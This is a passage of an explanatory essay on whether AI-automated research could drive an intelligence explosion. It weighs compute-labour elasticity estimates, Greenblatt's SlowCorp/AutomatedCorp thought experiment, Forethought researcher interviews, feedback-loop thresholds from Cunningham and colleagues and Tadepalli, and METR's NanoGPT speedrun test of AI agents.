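Davidson estimates the elasticity at between about 0.83 and 1. His estimate rests largely on his judgement that a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible, given how much researchers could gain from better designs, smaller trials and stopping bad experiments early. That judgement is close to the conclusion he is arguing for. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion and possibly a lot later. Even early on, the difference between these elasticities isn't negligible, since 1,000 times as much labour raises research effort about tenfold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

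A research note that Forethought presents as rough gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The wide range is appropriate for a rough estimate.

### One week, one year or fifty years

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examines the same disagreement with a thought experiment about three companies. All three have the same total amount of computing, but they differ in how much time and how many people they have to use it.

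| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of leading AI companies today | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so their chips are 50 times slower relative to their thinking than they would be for human researchers.

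Most people would expect SlowCorp to waste much of its computing, because its staff have only a week to think of experiments, run them and learn from the results. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects it to speed up research at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. He argues that anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up research has to explain why losing so much labour would slow research far more than gaining as much would speed it up.

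Complementarity is one possible explanation. At an elasticity of 0.71, a laboratory with a hundredth of the researchers would be 26 times slower, while one with 100 times as many would be only 3.9 times as fast. The two effects are equal and opposite only if the elasticity is 1, so expecting symmetry largely assumes that value. Greenblatt defends the expectation by arguing that nothing suggests extra labour stops helping at today's particular balance of people and chips. Researchers with much slower minds could wrongly argue, in the same way, that human speed would add little to their own laboratories.

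The first half of the comparison also implies a guess about the value of more computing power. SlowCorp has 50 times as much computing per week as NormalCorp, but only a fifth of the staff, and they are less able. If Greenblatt is right, SlowCorp makes at most about five times as much progress per week.

SlowCorp also can't finish any training run that takes longer than a week, a handicap unrelated to its staff. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this limit, which removes the difference between more chips and faster chips that Trammell emphasises. Judging SlowCorp by today's methods is also unfair, because they developed in laboratories with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always had as many chips per person as SlowCorp would probably have automated much more of its testing and learned to split large runs more finely.

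### Are large experiments the scarce input?

Computing power for AI research has grown enormously since AlexNet, and progress has continued with very different numbers of chips per researcher. This suggests that progress doesn't require a fixed ratio of compute to researchers. The evidence is weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, because the number of experiments that size has grown much less than total compute.

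Some methods seem to need large models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in which one researcher pointed out that training a model on human ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, running more quick trials on the smaller models would not have revealed the method's value.

Davidson disputes this argument in Forethought's note on bottlenecks. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against an elasticity of exactly zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies hired many more researchers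 over the same period, and estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to rule out a modest slowdown.

A laboratory could also aim for a smaller model. If the target model needs a tenth of the training compute, the same budget allows ten times as many experiments near full size. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithmic progress would take about two years to make up for the tenfold loss of training compute. Aiming smaller is worthwhile only if it makes research much faster and the smaller model is still capable enough to show whether the methods work.

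### What researchers expected

Forethought interviewed five current and former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They imagined replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

Most of them said the main remaining limit was the time that experiments take. One said their company already had experiments waiting for chips. They still expected automation to help, because the copies could choose better experiments, write the code faster, catch mistakes and stop unpromising runs early.

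| Researcher | Overall speed-up | Speed-up from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from eliminating all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 15–20% |

The overall figures compare how long the same progress would take with and without automation. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project. Much of the disagreement is evidently about whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the researchers most optimistic about small experiments also gave some of the highest overall estimates.

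Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. In the formula for research effort, 900 times as much labour produces gains of that size if the elasticity is between about 0.5 and 0.93. These researchers therefore treated compute and labour as imperfect complements. This conversion is rough because it gives the two inputs equal weight and ignores duplicated work.

The sample is tiny. Forethought found the researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. They gave their guesses before AI agents did much real research.

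### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity. They ask how much more productive research has to become, for each improvement in AI, before progress keeps accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. On that assumption, each 1% improvement in efficiency has required about 1% more research effort.

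A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to an estimate from Epoch AI's data, so a 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the improved AI to supply the next 1% of research effort by itself, each ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15% (0.01 ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

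If the return is 1 and the doubled chip permanently raises research effort by 40%, methods end up roughly 40% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. If methods improve threefold per year, that gain equals almost four months of algorithmic progress, in addition to whatever the laboratory gains from a larger final run. Progress is faster for a while and then returns to its old rate, because later ideas are harder to find. The speedup lasts only if chips start improving at a faster rate, or if the better AI makes researchers sufficiently more productive.

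To see whether current AI does this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model didn't speed up engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported being about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

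The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4.4% per point. The 9% also measures only people's productivity, while research depends on compute as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a third of the weight in research, a 9% rise in staff productivity adds only about 3% to total research effort.

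But the threshold is just as uncertain. If research effort triples each year and algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold, the highest published estimate, the threshold falls to about 7%. At the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, it rises to 42%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may help more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation suggests that acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining, but it can't show how far away self-sustaining acceleration is.

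AI companies could supply much of the missing data. Outsiders don't know how much these companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would give the first direct estimates of how much research gains from faster experiments.

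### A newer estimate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) identifies two conditions for the feedback loop. AI systems have to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. They also have to do more work per unit of compute, or a fixed number of chips will be spread over more and more tasks.

For each condition, he calculates a return that has to be greater than 1. The return for the share of tasks is about 3.5, based on METR's time horizons and task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This estimate assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software, and that the pattern continues for much longer tasks.

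The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. No simulation in the slowest fifth for that rate produced an explosion, while 85% in the fastest fifth did.

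Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs become the bottleneck. His results therefore show whether AI labour could replace human labour, and they are too optimistic if large experiments are scarce.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

Measured speed-ups tend to shrink as the measure gets broader. Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and METR estimates a twofold speed-up in how fast Anthropic's models improve at well-specified tasks. These figures cover different periods, so they don't measure how much of the gain disappears at each stage. More code also doesn't automatically mean more research. In one survey, only 4 of 18 Anthropic staff thought Mythos Preview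 could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on its tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of training until there is little left to improve. For example, if a kernel already runs at half its maximum possible speed, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed.

In July 2026, METR tested how much AI agents could improve the NanoGPT speedrun on their own. It ran six expensive attempts, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Based on interviews with two successful competitors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then estimated the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. For the best agents, which used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, this was at most about $3,000, and people were the better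 investment above that. METR spent over $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because the improvements they reported were random variation in training times.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, even though each training run takes less than two minutes. METR had given the agents constant access to four machines with H100 chips, which they probably used wastefully, and it thinks cheaper experiments would have been unlikely to raise the best speed-up they reached. Faster chips would have made the same discoveries cheaper, but the agents would still have run out of good ideas. METR didn't test people and agents working together, who might use the extra experiments better than either could alone.
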